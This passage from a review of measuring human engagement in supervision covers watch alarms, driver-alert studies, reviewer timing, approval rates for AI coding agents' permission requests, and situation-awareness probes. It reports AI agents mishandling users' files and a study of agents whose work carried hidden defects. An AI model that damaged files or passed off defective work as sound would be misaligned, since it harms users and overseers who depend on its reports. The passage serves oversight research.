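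The third case, a harder one, is the March 2025 collision of the container ship Solong with an anchored tanker, the Stena Immaculate, off the English coast. One of the Solong's crew is presumed dead. The Maritime Executive's *Prosecutors Assert Stena Immaculate Collision Was Entirely Avoidable* reported the prosecution's case that the tanker would have been visible on radar for about 36 minutes and that the captain had turned the watch alarm off. The prosecutor told the court that the captain "did nothing, absolutely nothing, to avoid the collision", according to Tobin and Rudy of Reuters. The captain testified that he had stayed on the bridge throughout his watch. He denied falling asleep and said the alarm had nothing to do with the collision, according to The Maritime Executive's *Solong Captain Denies Falling Asleep Before Hitting Stena Immaculate*.

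If the watchkeeper was awake on the bridge, he was probably right about the alarm, because he would have pressed the button whenever it was due and the log would have shown no missed responses while the ship closed on the tanker. The UK's maritime regulator tells crews to use these alarms to support a proper lookout, not to replace one (MCA, 2025).

An assessor who receives a log with no missed prompts should check that it also records every prompt issued. If it records only misses, a month in which the operator answered every prompt may look the same as a month in which the alarm was off.

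### Williston: hands on the wheel only after an alert

In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck that was turning across its path near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot had been steering for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, during which the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds, each time after a visual alert or a warning sound. A reconstruction showed that he had at least 10.4 seconds to see the truck and react, but neither he nor the car changed speed. The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention, which it said resulted from overreliance on the automation.

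The driver was awake enough to respond to alerts, and a log of his replies would have shown that. It is more revealing that the car never detected his hands without an alert. This suggests that such logs are better used to separate the actions an operator takes on her own initiative from those she takes in response to a prompt. In the control room, an operator who opens the valve's trend display without being asked has shown some interest in the valve. This measure is less reliable on a quiet night, when even an engaged operator may have little to do.

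The driver in the Williston crash may have held the wheel for longer than the recorded 25 seconds, because the sensor measured force on the wheel and might not have registered a hand resting lightly on it. Later research on Autopilot showed how often such contact goes undetected.

### Better replies and worse attention

Mueller and colleagues, at IIHS and MIT's AgeLab, studied how drivers' responses to alerts change with practice. They used data from 14 people who had never driven with partial automation. Each had about 90 minutes of training, then drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month while cameras recorded their hands, face and surroundings. The drivers covered 12,161 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 alerts. About 98% of these ended at the first stage, after an average of 3.07 seconds.

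| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage alerts per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a first-stage alert | 3.45 s | 3.08 s |
| Alert periods that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

Video from around the first-stage alerts shows that these drivers became less attentive between the first and fourth weeks, although their handling of alerts alone would suggest that they had improved. The share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. The shares of time spent looking off the road and on activities unrelated to driving each rose by 9 points. Drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner once an alert had ended. Over the same period, they let far fewer alerts escalate and ended the first stage a little sooner, and lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth.

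Mueller and colleagues conclude that the drivers had learned the timing of the alerts and used the gaps between them. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), IIHS president David Harkey said that if a system trains drivers to think that paying attention means "nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", they will do that.

The sensor made errors in both directions. In 52% of the first-stage alerts for which the video was clear enough to judge, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough to register. In 126 cases, the driver ended the alert with a knee or another body part. The alert also drew drivers' eyes away from the road. They spent 77% of the ten seconds before a first-stage alert looking at the road, but only 56% of the alert itself, because many looked at the centre screen where the message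 was.

The study had only 14 drivers, 12 of them men, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. Glance data were missing for about a third of the first-stage alerts, often because of darkness or sunglasses. The researchers analysed behaviour only around alerts. The cars ran software from 2021 and 2022 that did not use the cabin camera to monitor the driver, so the results can't be assumed to hold for later versions that do.

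*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), a companion study, tested an older system, Volvo's Pilot Assist, which also used torque sensors to check for hands on the wheel. Between November 2016 and May 2019, the researchers lent 2017 Volvo S90s with the system to 29 drivers for four weeks each. Volvo's dealers updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. They measured the share of time drivers on motorways and similar roads spent using a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming or handling objects.

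| Group | Manual driving, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual driving, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (before the updates) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (after the first) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (after both) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Only group C, which had nine drivers, was distracted more than 30% of the time, though people sometimes quote this study as if the figure applied to all its drivers. Groups A and B were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but in the last two weeks they were more distracted with it. That reversal is based on an hour of driving or less in each group, so a few trips could easily account for it.

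Group B drivers had some contact with the wheel practically all the time they used Pilot Assist. In the last two weeks, group C drivers had both hands off the wheel for only 2% of the time but were distracted for a third of it. Even a perfect hands-on-wheel sensor would rarely have flagged drivers in either group.

Group C was also the only group to drive with Volvo's stronger reminders, which turned from amber to red and added pulsing tones. The group's distraction can't confidently be attributed to the reminders, because these drivers also did much more motorway driving and had training that emphasised the system's benefits. But nothing in the study suggests that the stronger reminders made drivers more attentive.

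Replying quickly to a prompt is also different from taking over quickly, which requires the operator to work out what is going wrong, and from quickly answering a question about the situation.

### How long a review takes

When a reviewer checks documents or an AI system's decisions, the log usually records when she opened and decided each case. Suppose a file is 600 words long. At 240 words a minute, a typical pace for an adult reading silently, it takes two and a half minutes to read. If she approves it after 20 seconds, she has had time to read about 80 words.

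Some people read faster than that, so an assessor should assume a generous speed before accusing someone of not reading. At 400 words a minute, she could have read about 133 words in the 20 seconds, which is less than a quarter of the file. She would have needed to read 1,800 words a minute to finish it. If she had not seen the file before, it is therefore very safe to conclude that she did not read all of it.

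She may not have needed to read all of it. If the decision depends on one date and one signature, 20 seconds may be enough. The assessor has to establish what an adequate review of the case involves before working out the minimum time it could take.

The same arithmetic works without records of individual cases. At the ordinary pace of 2.5 minutes per file, a reviewer could read at most 192 files in an eight-hour shift, even without breaks. If she approved 300, she cannot have read them all at that pace, and a safety case that relies on her reading them is clearly wrong. This check is often the easiest, since it needs only a headcount and the number of decisions.

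Times that are merely short are much less decisive. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) had to decide which short times to reject in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of software developers about AI coding agents, which write code and run commands on a developer's behalf. They offered six dollars for a valid response, and people who tested the questionnaire took a median of 24 minutes. Among the 379 responses that came through social media and referrals and passed the basic checks, the completion times seemed to form two groups, one fast and one slow. Wu and colleagues fitted two overlapping curves to the times and found that a response that took 13.2 minutes was equally likely to belong to either group. They discarded the 251 responses that took less than 13 minutes.

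The time cut-off removes two-minute responses, which are almost certainly careless, but also 12-minute responses, which could well have come from fast and conscientious developers. Some slower responses were also poor. The researchers manually checked 38 of the 210 responses that survived the cut-off and threw out seven. One had identical ratings in five grids of questions and a written answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

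Someone assessing reviewers could also use their method. She could plot decision times for comparable cases and look for a separate cluster of very fast decisions, instead of choosing a threshold by intuition. She would then inspect the cases in that cluster to find out whether the reviewer handled them badly.

A long response time is weak evidence of engagement, partly because it usually includes time the reviewer spent on other things. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the median delay from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The added delay was probably time in a longer queue rather than reading time, and the reviewers' comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review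 in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

Counting only the time when the case is open and the reviewer is scrolling or typing gives a better estimate, but like a long dwell time, it can't distinguish careful reading from daydreaming.

Even careful reading sometimes fails because the reviewer lacks the information she needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of AI agents mishandling users' files. User review contributed to the problem in 105 of them, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative. These prompts showed the agent's command but not what it would do to the files. For instance, a short command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains, which the user can't learn from the command however long she studies it.

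### What an approval rate can show

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission to act, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users could be rubber-stamping the requests, but they could equally be supervising sensibly if nearly all the requests are harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that most of them probably are.

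The approval rate mixes together three things that an assessor would want to know separately. If *p* is the share of requests that the user ought to refuse, *H* her hit rate and *F* her false-alarm rate, then

approval rate = 1 − *pH* − (1 − *p*)*F*.

Two users can approve the same share of requests but catch very different numbers of dangerous ones. Suppose each reviews 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous, and approves 97%. A careful user might refuse 9 of the dangerous requests and, out of caution, 21 harmless ones, while a user who refuses 30 at random would catch an average of 0.3 dangerous ones.

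The approval rate becomes informative once an independent check has estimated *p*, the share of requests that are dangerous. A user cannot catch more dangerous requests than she refuses in total, so the fraction she catches is at most (1 − approval rate) / *p*. If an audit finds that 5% of requests were dangerous and she approved 99% of all requests, she caught at most a fifth of the dangerous ones. If she approved 97% and only 1% were dangerous, the formula sets no limit, and she could have caught all of them or none.

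Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already answered 50 or more requests. Nobody could have learned this from the approval rate, because it would have been high in any case.

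Anthropic had an interest in a poor human score because it published these results to argue for replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which caught 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment where a bad command could not damage anything of theirs. They did know they were being evaluated, which would normally make people more careful, but they did not know on what.

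The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may well read plans more closely, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with, and a user may reject one because she prefers a different design rather than because she has spotted a danger. Comparing override rates for different kinds of decision can therefore mislead, even for the same person.

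Surveys give a rough idea of how closely people review what they approve. Of the 203 developers in Wu and colleagues' final sample, who answered in August and September 2026, 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code itself and 67% among the others, but this difference could be due to chance. So an assessor should not assume that a developer who is strict about code is also strict about commands. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to say they did this (70%) than those who did not (43%). People may misjudge their own habits, though few have an obvious reason to exaggerate their carelessness, and the sample was not representative.

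A rising approval rate is hard to interpret for a similar reason. In Yu and colleagues' data, reviewers approved 27.9% of AI-written code changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Most of the other reviews contained only comments, so a low approval rate does not mean frequent rejection. The changes did not get smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months. Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, mainly because the reviewers who approved more also commented less.

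That argument is weaker than it looks, because reviewers would also have approved more and commented less if the agents' code had improved. The approval rate followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the date, which is some evidence that better code was not the whole explanation. But Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so we cannot tell how much of the extra trust was deserved.

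Approval logs also omit every action taken without a permission request. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off these requests or disabled them for a type of command. Since August, new sessions on several of its plans have used the automated check by default. The remaining requests may be the unusual ones, so a user's approval rate could fall even if she reads as carefully as before.

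Some users, instead of approving each action, watch the agent work and stop it when it goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. Wu and colleagues cite usage records in which experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Someone who supervises this way may be more engaged than someone who clicks "approve" every minute, even though her approval log would be nearly empty.

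### Why quotas and minimum times backfire

An override quota doesn't show whether reviewers are engaged, and it can harm the people affected by the decisions. Suppose an organisation embarrassed by a 99% approval rate requires reviewers to override 5% of an AI system's decisions, and the system is wrong in 1% of cases. A reviewer with 1,000 cases must override 50, although only 10 are wrong, so she has to reverse at least 40 sound decisions. A reviewer who doesn't read the cases can meet the quota by picking 50 at random, which would correct 0.5 errors on average. Both reviewers would have the same override rate. The quota also becomes more harmful as the system improves, because reviewers have to reverse more sound decisions.

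A minimum review time can make careless reviews harder to detect. If the "approve" button for the 600-word file stays inactive for two and a half minutes, a conscientious reviewer loses little time, but a careless one can do something else until the button works. Every review in the log then lasts at least two and a half minutes, so the log no longer contains times too short for someone to have read the file, which were its only conclusive evidence.

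Both signals are more useful for choosing which cases to check again. Yu and colleagues suggest that teams recheck long runs of approvals by one reviewer, and teams could also recheck very fast approvals. If the second reviewer decides without seeing the first decision, the team can count the errors the first reviewer let through, which it can't do from response times or approval rates alone. This works only if the second reviewer reads the files, and she will be under the same time pressure as the first.

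## Questioning the operator about the situation

An assessor can learn more about what an operator understands by asking her than by watching her eyes or timing her replies to a prompt. A question about the cooling valve would have shown that our control-room operator had lost track of the plant's state. Questions can also test understanding and prediction (levels 2 and 3 of situation awareness), which gaze and response times seldom reveal.

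In a freeze probe, the experimenter pauses a simulation and hides the displays before asking the operator about, for example, a valve. She has to answer from memory, because she can't look at the valve when the question brings it to mind. In a real-time probe, the experimenter asks the question while the task continues and the displays stay visible, and times her answer.

### How a freeze probe works

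Mica Endsley, who devised the three-level account of situation awareness, also created the best-known freeze probe, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). An assessor who uses it goes through these steps:

1. Work out what the operator must know to do the job.
2. Write questions for each of the three levels, and try them out.
3. Give the operator three to five practice runs, so that the procedure itself doesn't confuse her.
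4. Start the simulation and freeze it at a random moment, but not in the first three minutes.
5. Hide every display and ask about 10 to 15 questions, taking no more than two minutes.
6. Restart the simulation and freeze it again after another three to six minutes, for at least two or three freezes in all.
7. Score each answer against the true state of the simulation at the moment it froze.

In *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) take these numbers from published protocols and urge assessors to keep to them.

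The first step takes the most work. *Situation Awareness Measurement*, by Salmon, Stanton and colleagues, describes a standard procedure that combines interviews with experts, questionnaires and goal-directed task analysis. The analyst lists the operator's goals, then the decisions each goal requires, then the information each decision requires. In the chemical plant, one goal is to keep the reactor temperature within limits, and one decision is whether to cut the feed. To make that decision, the operator needs to know the temperature, the valve position, how fast the valve is opening and how much time is left.

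She also needs to know the temperature at which the relief valve opens, but that is the same every night, so a question about it would test her training rather than her awareness. *Real-time assessment of triage nurse situational awareness (SA)* makes the same distinction for emergency nurses, asking only about information that changes during the task and leaving out policies and guidelines. The researchers dropped five of their 35 initial questions after a pilot, and three more after three experts rated the rest for relevance. A good question must also be clear and have a plainly right or wrong answer, according to Endsley's criteria as summarised in *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*.

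Level 1 answers are simple to score because the simulator stores every reading. Predictions are harder to score. SKYbrary's *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)*, a method sheet for air traffic control, calls for an experienced observer to judge what someone with perfect knowledge of the situation would have predicted. If the simulator can continue from the frozen moment with nobody intervening, the assessor can compare the prediction with what happens.

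### Six questions for the control room

Suppose a simulator reproduces the night of the clogging heat exchanger and freezes at three o'clock. The assessor could ask these questions, each with four options:

| Level | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How far open is the cooling-water valve? | More than 90% |
| 1 | How has the reactor temperature changed in the past hour? | It has not changed |
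| 2 | Which equipment, if any, is working less well than at eleven o'clock? | The heat exchanger |
| 2 | How much of the valve's range does the controller have left? | Less than a tenth |
| 3 | If nobody intervenes, how long can the controller hold the temperature steady? | 30 to 60 minutes |
| 3 | If nobody intervenes, what will the temperature be doing at half past four? | Rising |

Our operator has been watching only the temperature, so she would get the second question right and probably miss the other five. A question that began "The valve has been opening all night" would give away the fact she had missed, so the wording must avoid such hints. She answers in ranges, because even an engaged operator may not remember whether the valve stood at 91% or 92%.

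The assessor should also freeze some simulations in which nothing is wrong, so that "none" and "steady" are sometimes the correct answers. Otherwise an operator could score well by always predicting trouble.

### What a score of 60% means

Suppose the assessor freezes the simulation three times and asks ten four-option questions each time. The operator gets 18 of the 30 right, or 60%. Some of those will be lucky guesses. If she knew *K* answers and guessed the rest blindly, she would get a quarter of the rest right on average, so *K* + (30 − *K*)/4 = 18, which gives *K* = 14. She probably knew about 14 of the 30 answers, or 47%. The general formula for a question with *c* options is

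corrected score = (raw score − 1/*c*) / (1 − 1/*c*).

The correction is too small if she can rule out some of the options, so implausible options inflate the score.

The total can also hide the most useful result. Suppose the 30 questions were split evenly among the levels:

| Level | Correct | Raw score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: perceiving | 9 of 10 | 90% | 87% |
| 2: understanding | 6 of 10 | 60% | 47% |
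| 3: predicting | 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% |
| All | 18 of 30 | 60% | 47% |

This operator reads the displays well but can hardly predict anything from them. Another operator could answer six questions correctly at every level and have the same total score. Moens and colleagues advise against combining scores across levels for this kind of reason.

Thirty questions are also too few for a precise result. A raw score of 18 out of 30 is compatible with a true score from about 42% to 75%. The real uncertainty is larger, because an operator who has missed the valve will get several related questions wrong. Each assessor also writes different questions, so 60% on one test is not comparable with 60% on another. To interpret a score, an assessor needs results on the same questions from operators who were clearly following the process.

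### How a real-time probe works

The best-known real-time probe is the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which the psychologist Francis Durso and his colleagues developed. The assessor signals that a question is waiting, for example by telephone or with a message on the screen, and the operator accepts when she has time. The assessor then asks one question while the process continues and every display stays visible, and records whether the answer was right and how long the operator took to give it.

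Accuracy alone is not very informative here, because an operator who knows nothing about the valve can read the number off the display. Response time helps to separate people who give the same correct answer. If operators are asked how far open the valve is, one who already knows might answer in a second and a half, one who doesn't know but remembers where the reading is might take four seconds, and one who has to search the console might take fifteen. SPAM therefore gives some credit for knowing where to look, which is sensible in a job where nobody memorises every reading.

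The time between the signal and the operator's acceptance mainly indicates how busy she is, so an assessor should record it separately from the time she takes to answer.

In *Assessing the Situation Awareness of Pilots Engaged in Self Spacing*, Strybel, Vu and colleagues tested both methods on pilots who had to keep their own distance from other traffic during a simulated approach to an airport. How much the pilots' airspeed varied was predicted by response time with SPAM and by accuracy with SAGAT. This is expected if the pilots' awareness was reflected in how quickly they answered when they could see the displays, as in SPAM, and in how accurately they answered when they could not, as in SAGAT.

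Response time also depends on how fast operators read, whether they double-check before answering, and whether they rush and make mistakes. An assessor can reduce these problems by timing only correct answers, reporting accuracy alongside response times, and comparing each operator's times with their own times on easy questions unrelated to the process.

### How well the two methods detect differences

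The largest comparison, *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021), covers 243 studies. It reports how often each method detected a difference in awareness between two conditions, such as two displays or two levels of automation, when researchers had expected one. SAGAT did so in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended, with real freezes, adequate samples and separate analysis of levels or questions. SPAM did so in 64% of studies and other real-time probes in 73%.

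Endsley created SAGAT, so she had an interest in the outcome. Many other researchers ran the underlying studies, which reduces the concern, but she chose how to count them.

The 88 studies Endsley left out of the 94% figure must have had a success rate of about 79%, which is still well above SPAM's. Part of the improvement may have nothing to do with following the SAGAT procedure, because larger samples make a real difference easier to detect with any method. Another part may come from how successes were counted. According to Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Endsley counted a study as a success if at least one of its comparisons was statistically significant. If researchers compare two groups on ten independent questions and there is no real difference, there is still a 40% chance of at least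 one significant result. Analysing each question separately was one of the criteria for using SAGAT as intended, and it gives a study more chances to succeed under this rule.

It is also unclear whether a method has failed when it finds no difference between an old display and a new one. The method may be insensitive, or the new display may be no better.

Moens and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about SAGAT from broader evidence. They reviewed 14 systematic reviews, which together covered at least 477 studies, and identified 38 tools for measuring situation awareness. These were self-ratings, observer ratings, probes and physiological measures such as eye tracking. They recommend SAGAT as current best practice because it has the most extensive evidence of validity, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to.

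Moens and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for SAGAT's validity comes from Endsley's reviews, so this isn't independent confirmation of her result. They also point out that researchers often validate other tools by comparing them with SAGAT, which favours tools that resemble it. They describe SAGAT as more predictive of performance than real-time probes, whereas Endsley's abstract calls SAGAT and SPAM equally predictive.

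The evidence on reliability (whether a test gives consistent results) is much weaker. In a study of nursing students, a standard index of how well SAGAT questions agree with one another ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Moens and colleagues found no reliability evidence for real-time probes or for variants of SAGAT. One variant, the Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory, would be an obvious candidate for our plant, but Endsley had only four studies of its sensitivity, with a success rate of 75%.

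Low reliability matters more when judging a person than when judging a display. A researcher can average the scores of thirty operators and find that one display is better, even if each score is rough. An assessor deciding whether an operator is fit to supervise a reactor has only that operator's scores. Most of the evidence for SAGAT supports using it to compare displays.

*Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) notes that systems under test are commonly required to maintain or improve situation awareness, but testers have no single standard method for measuring it.

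### How far awareness predicts performance

An awareness score is useful in a safety case only if people with better scores also handle trouble better. Endsley's meta-analysis reported an average correlation with performance of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Bakdash and colleagues showed that these averages are too high, because Endsley included only results that were statistically significant or nearly so. The typical study had 24 participants. In a study of that size, a correlation has to be about 0.27 to be even marginally significant, so the average of the included results must exceed 0.27 even if the true correlation is zero. When Bakdash and colleagues added the non-significant results from 38 of her papers, the overall average fell from 0.46 to 0.29. Even 0.29 may be too high, because in 14 of the papers they found 139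 further results that the researchers had evidently tested but not reported in detail, generally because they were not significant.

Bakdash and colleagues then ran a larger meta-analysis, with 678 results from 77 papers and ten measures of awareness. The correlation between awareness and task performance averaged 0.26, and the plausible range for an individual result ran from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which pools 87 studies published from 2000 to 2024, also finds a moderate positive relationship between the two.

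A correlation of 0.26 is small for judging individuals. If both scores follow a normal distribution, about 58% of the operators in the top half for awareness would also be in the top half for performance, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated.

The correlation between awareness and performance is weak partly because short tests are noisy, which lowers any correlation, and partly because performance also depends on skill, authority and time. A weak correlation is therefore no reason to think awareness is unimportant.

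Another possible explanation is that both scores partly reflect general ability. *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment* (de Winter, Eisma and colleagues, 2018) cites a study of 89 people in which SAGAT added too little to a prediction of air traffic control performance beyond ordinary cognitive tests. If that result holds more widely, SAGAT may partly measure how capable people are rather than whether they are following the situation now. Endsley found no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory, which is evidence against a role for working memory but not against a role for general intelligence.

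Results also vary by job. In the studies that de Winter and colleagues list, SAGAT scores correlated at 0.41 with how well 41 pilots handled simulated emergencies, but did not correlate significantly with the performance of 36 control-room operators. An assessor at the chemical plant therefore can't assume that the pilots' figure applies there, and would need to check the correlation on the plant's own simulator.

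### Why self-ratings track confidence

Asking operators how aware they were would take much less work. Operators fill out the best-known questionnaire, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), after the task. It requires no simulator, freeze or new questions for each job, and researchers still rely on it. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), for example, uses SART to measure the awareness of people supervising autonomous vehicles.

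An operator can rate her awareness only from what she knows. Our operator doesn't know that the valve has moved, so she has no reason to give herself a low score. An operator who has noticed the movement but can't explain it might rate herself lower, even though she is closer to discovering the fault.

Most studies that used both SART and a probe found no significant correlation between them, according to Moens and colleagues. Endsley's explanation is that self-ratings reflect confidence and workload more than awareness. This has some direct support from a study that used a variant of SAGAT that asks people how sure they are of each answer. People with higher SART scores were more confident in their answers but less accurate. Outcomes can also distort self-ratings, because people who have just done well may conclude that they knew what was happening.

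*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar gap when 36 people oversaw AI agents whose work contained hidden defects. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, although their defect detection rate varied substantially. Participants ran tests and inspected outputs but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. A survey of whether they had supervised the agent properly would have revealed few problems.

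Confidence is worth recording alongside a probe score. An operator who gets a question about a valve wrong will probably check the display if she is unsure of her answer, but probably not if she is certain. The assessor can identify operators who are wrong and certain only by asking for both an answer and a confidence rating.

### Six objections to freeze probes

De Winter and colleagues describe six problems with SAGAT that they think apply to every freeze probe. They are also promoting an alternative, which is to estimate awareness from eye movements. In their own experiment with six dials, eye movements predicted performance better than freeze-probe scores did. Their objections are still worth answering separately, because some are much stronger than others.

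The operator may forget some of the situation while she answers the questions. In a driving study that de Winter and colleagues cite, people lost information during the 14 seconds they took to report where the surrounding cars had been. Endsley replied that the delay had only a minor effect on scores in her experiments, and she concluded from a meta-analysis that SAGAT does not rely too heavily on memory. Forgetting is probably a bigger problem in fast-moving traffic than in a slow chemical process. Asking the questions in a different order at each freeze prevents the same items from always coming last.

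After a freeze, the operator returns to a process she has just answered questions about, so her later behaviour may not be typical. Endsley concluded from two studies in *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, the original validation of SAGAT, that the interruption was not intrusive. But De Winter and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment in which people performed worse with SAGAT interruptions than without them.

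Filling in a questionnaire in front of a blank screen is quite unlike running a reactor, so the answers are at best an indirect sign of what the operator was aware of while running it. The best available evidence on this is the correlation between the answers and performance, which suggests that the answers carry some information about the live task, but not a great deal.

Operators may be unable to report some of what they know. An experienced driver changes gear without thinking about it and might be unable to say which gear she was in. Endsley accepted that people process some information automatically, but argued that they can often recover it from long-term memory, that multiple-choice questions help them do so, and that people who expect questions remember more. De Winter and colleagues reply that these claims need testing. Even if the last claim is true, it creates a problem for assessors,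 because an operator who pays more attention when she expects questions will score higher than she would if she didn't expect them.

**Gaps between freezes.** An operator's awareness rises and falls, and a few freezes can miss the lapses. If an operator loses track of the plant for a tenth of the session, three freezes at random times have a 73% chance of missing every lapse. Adding freezes or sessions reduces the problem but interrupts the operator more. Real-time probes can also miss lapses that fall between questions.

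**Reliance on displays.** People check instruments instead of memorising readings, and hiding the instruments penalises those who do so sensibly. De Winter and colleagues describe a planning exercise in which SAGAT scores got worse as teams moved from voice communication to video and data links. Anyone choosing by those scores would have picked voice alone, even though the richer links supplied more information. This is the most serious objection to hiding displays in a control room, where checking a reading is often better than remembering it. In experiments with air traffic displays, hiding the displays made it harder for people to answer specific questions but not general ones. An assessor may therefore be able to reduce the problem by asking whether cooling is getting worse rather than asking for the exact flow rate.

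### Interruptions and why a live plant can't be frozen

Endsley's meta-analysis found that asking an operator questions during a task disrupted it more often than freezing the task to ask them. SPAM, which leaves the task running, harmed performance or increased workload in 6 of the 15 studies that checked, while none of 11 studies found such harm from SAGAT, which freezes it. This is probably because a freeze also stops the work, so nothing happens to the reactor while the operator answers.

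Finding no harm in 11 studies of SAGAT is less reassuring than it looks. Even if the true rate of harm were about one study in four, 11 studies would all show no harm roughly 5% of the time. Bakdash and colleagues add that Endsley treated non-significant results as showing no effect, though a small study can easily miss a real one. The 2004 experiment that found worse performance with SAGAT also seems inconsistent with a count of zero.

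None of this shows whether the questions themselves change the operator's awareness. An operator who has answered a question about the cooling valve may keep checking it for the rest of the session and perform better as a result. An assessor should therefore be cautious about her later answers on the same subject, and should not use a session with many questions to judge how well she monitors without them.

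There are far fewer ways to question an operator in a live plant. Operators can't pause a chemical reaction for two minutes to answer questions, and hiding the displays would keep them from noticing trouble while the reaction continued. Salmon and colleagues also consider pausing the task to ask questions unsuitable for many field exercises, where people in different places act on events as they happen. Some automated work is easier to pause. An AI coding agent, for example, can pause between actions if nothing else is waiting for it.

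SPAM can in principle work on a real shift because the displays stay visible. SKYbrary's *Situation Presence Assessment Method (SPAM)* accepts live use in air traffic control only with extreme care and only if the workload allows it without risk. A plant could be stricter and have a second qualified operator take over the console before the assessor asks anything. The first operator could then turn away from the displays and answer from memory, which comes close to a freeze without stopping the process. This arrangement requires two qualified people, and the handover must not include a briefing on the state of the plant.

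A simulator avoids the danger, but the operator is fresh and knows she is being tested, and SAGAT's recommended freezes are a few minutes apart. A good score would show that she can build up an accurate picture of the plant, but not that she maintains it through a quiet shift. A longer session with one or two late freezes would be closer to the real job, though it departs from the usual protocol and gives the assessor fewer answers to score.

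### How operators can pass without being engaged

The most obvious weakness is predictable questions. If a test always uses the same ten questions, an operator can keep track of ten readings and ignore the rest of the plant. She may do this without intending to cheat, because people naturally watch what they are asked about. To guard against this, a computer should draw questions at random from a bank much larger than any one test, and the scenarios should vary so that the correct answers differ. The plant should also keep the questions confidential, because test questions leak.

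Knowing the questions in advance does less harm if the question bank covers everything the operator has to know and the answers change with the state of the plant, because preparing for the test then largely means following the plant. Questions at levels 2 and 3 are especially hard to prepare for by rote, since the operator has to work out the answers from current readings.

Predictable timing has a similar effect, because an operator who knows when the questions will come can study the displays just beforehand. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations*, a study of a military training exercise, asked its questions at two predetermined times each day, so staff could have learned to expect them. *Virtual reality simulation with eye-tracking feedback versus mannequin-based training for situational awareness* froze a trauma-care scenario at minutes 3, 7 and 11. A fixed schedule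 matters less if participants do the scenario only once and don't know the times, but it would be a poor choice for operators who face the same test every year. Random times prevent this preparation if the range of possible times is wide enough.

SPAM lets the operator postpone a question, which creates a bias. She will tend to accept questions when the plant is quiet, which is also when she is most likely to know what is happening. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) reports that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose among people operating unmanned vehicles. Answers collected only in quiet periods would miss much of that fall. To limit the bias, the assessor can set a maximum wait, report unanswered questions instead of dropping them, and compare the workload when each question was offered with the workload when the operator accepted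 it. The assessor should not force an answer during a real emergency, so a question that expires should count as missing, not wrong.

If the displays are visible during questioning, the operator can look up the answer. A slow response can suggest that she did, but a practised operator can find a reading so quickly that the delay is hard to distinguish from a moment's thought. A camera or eye tracker can record whether she looked at the relevant display before answering. The assessor can also ask questions that no single display answers, such as how long the controller can hold the temperature before its valve is fully open. An operator who has been following the valve can answer almost at once, while one who has not must find the trend, estimate the rate and calculate the time. If a screen predicts when the valve will be fully open, either operator can look up this answer too.

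## Testing takeover with an unexpected event

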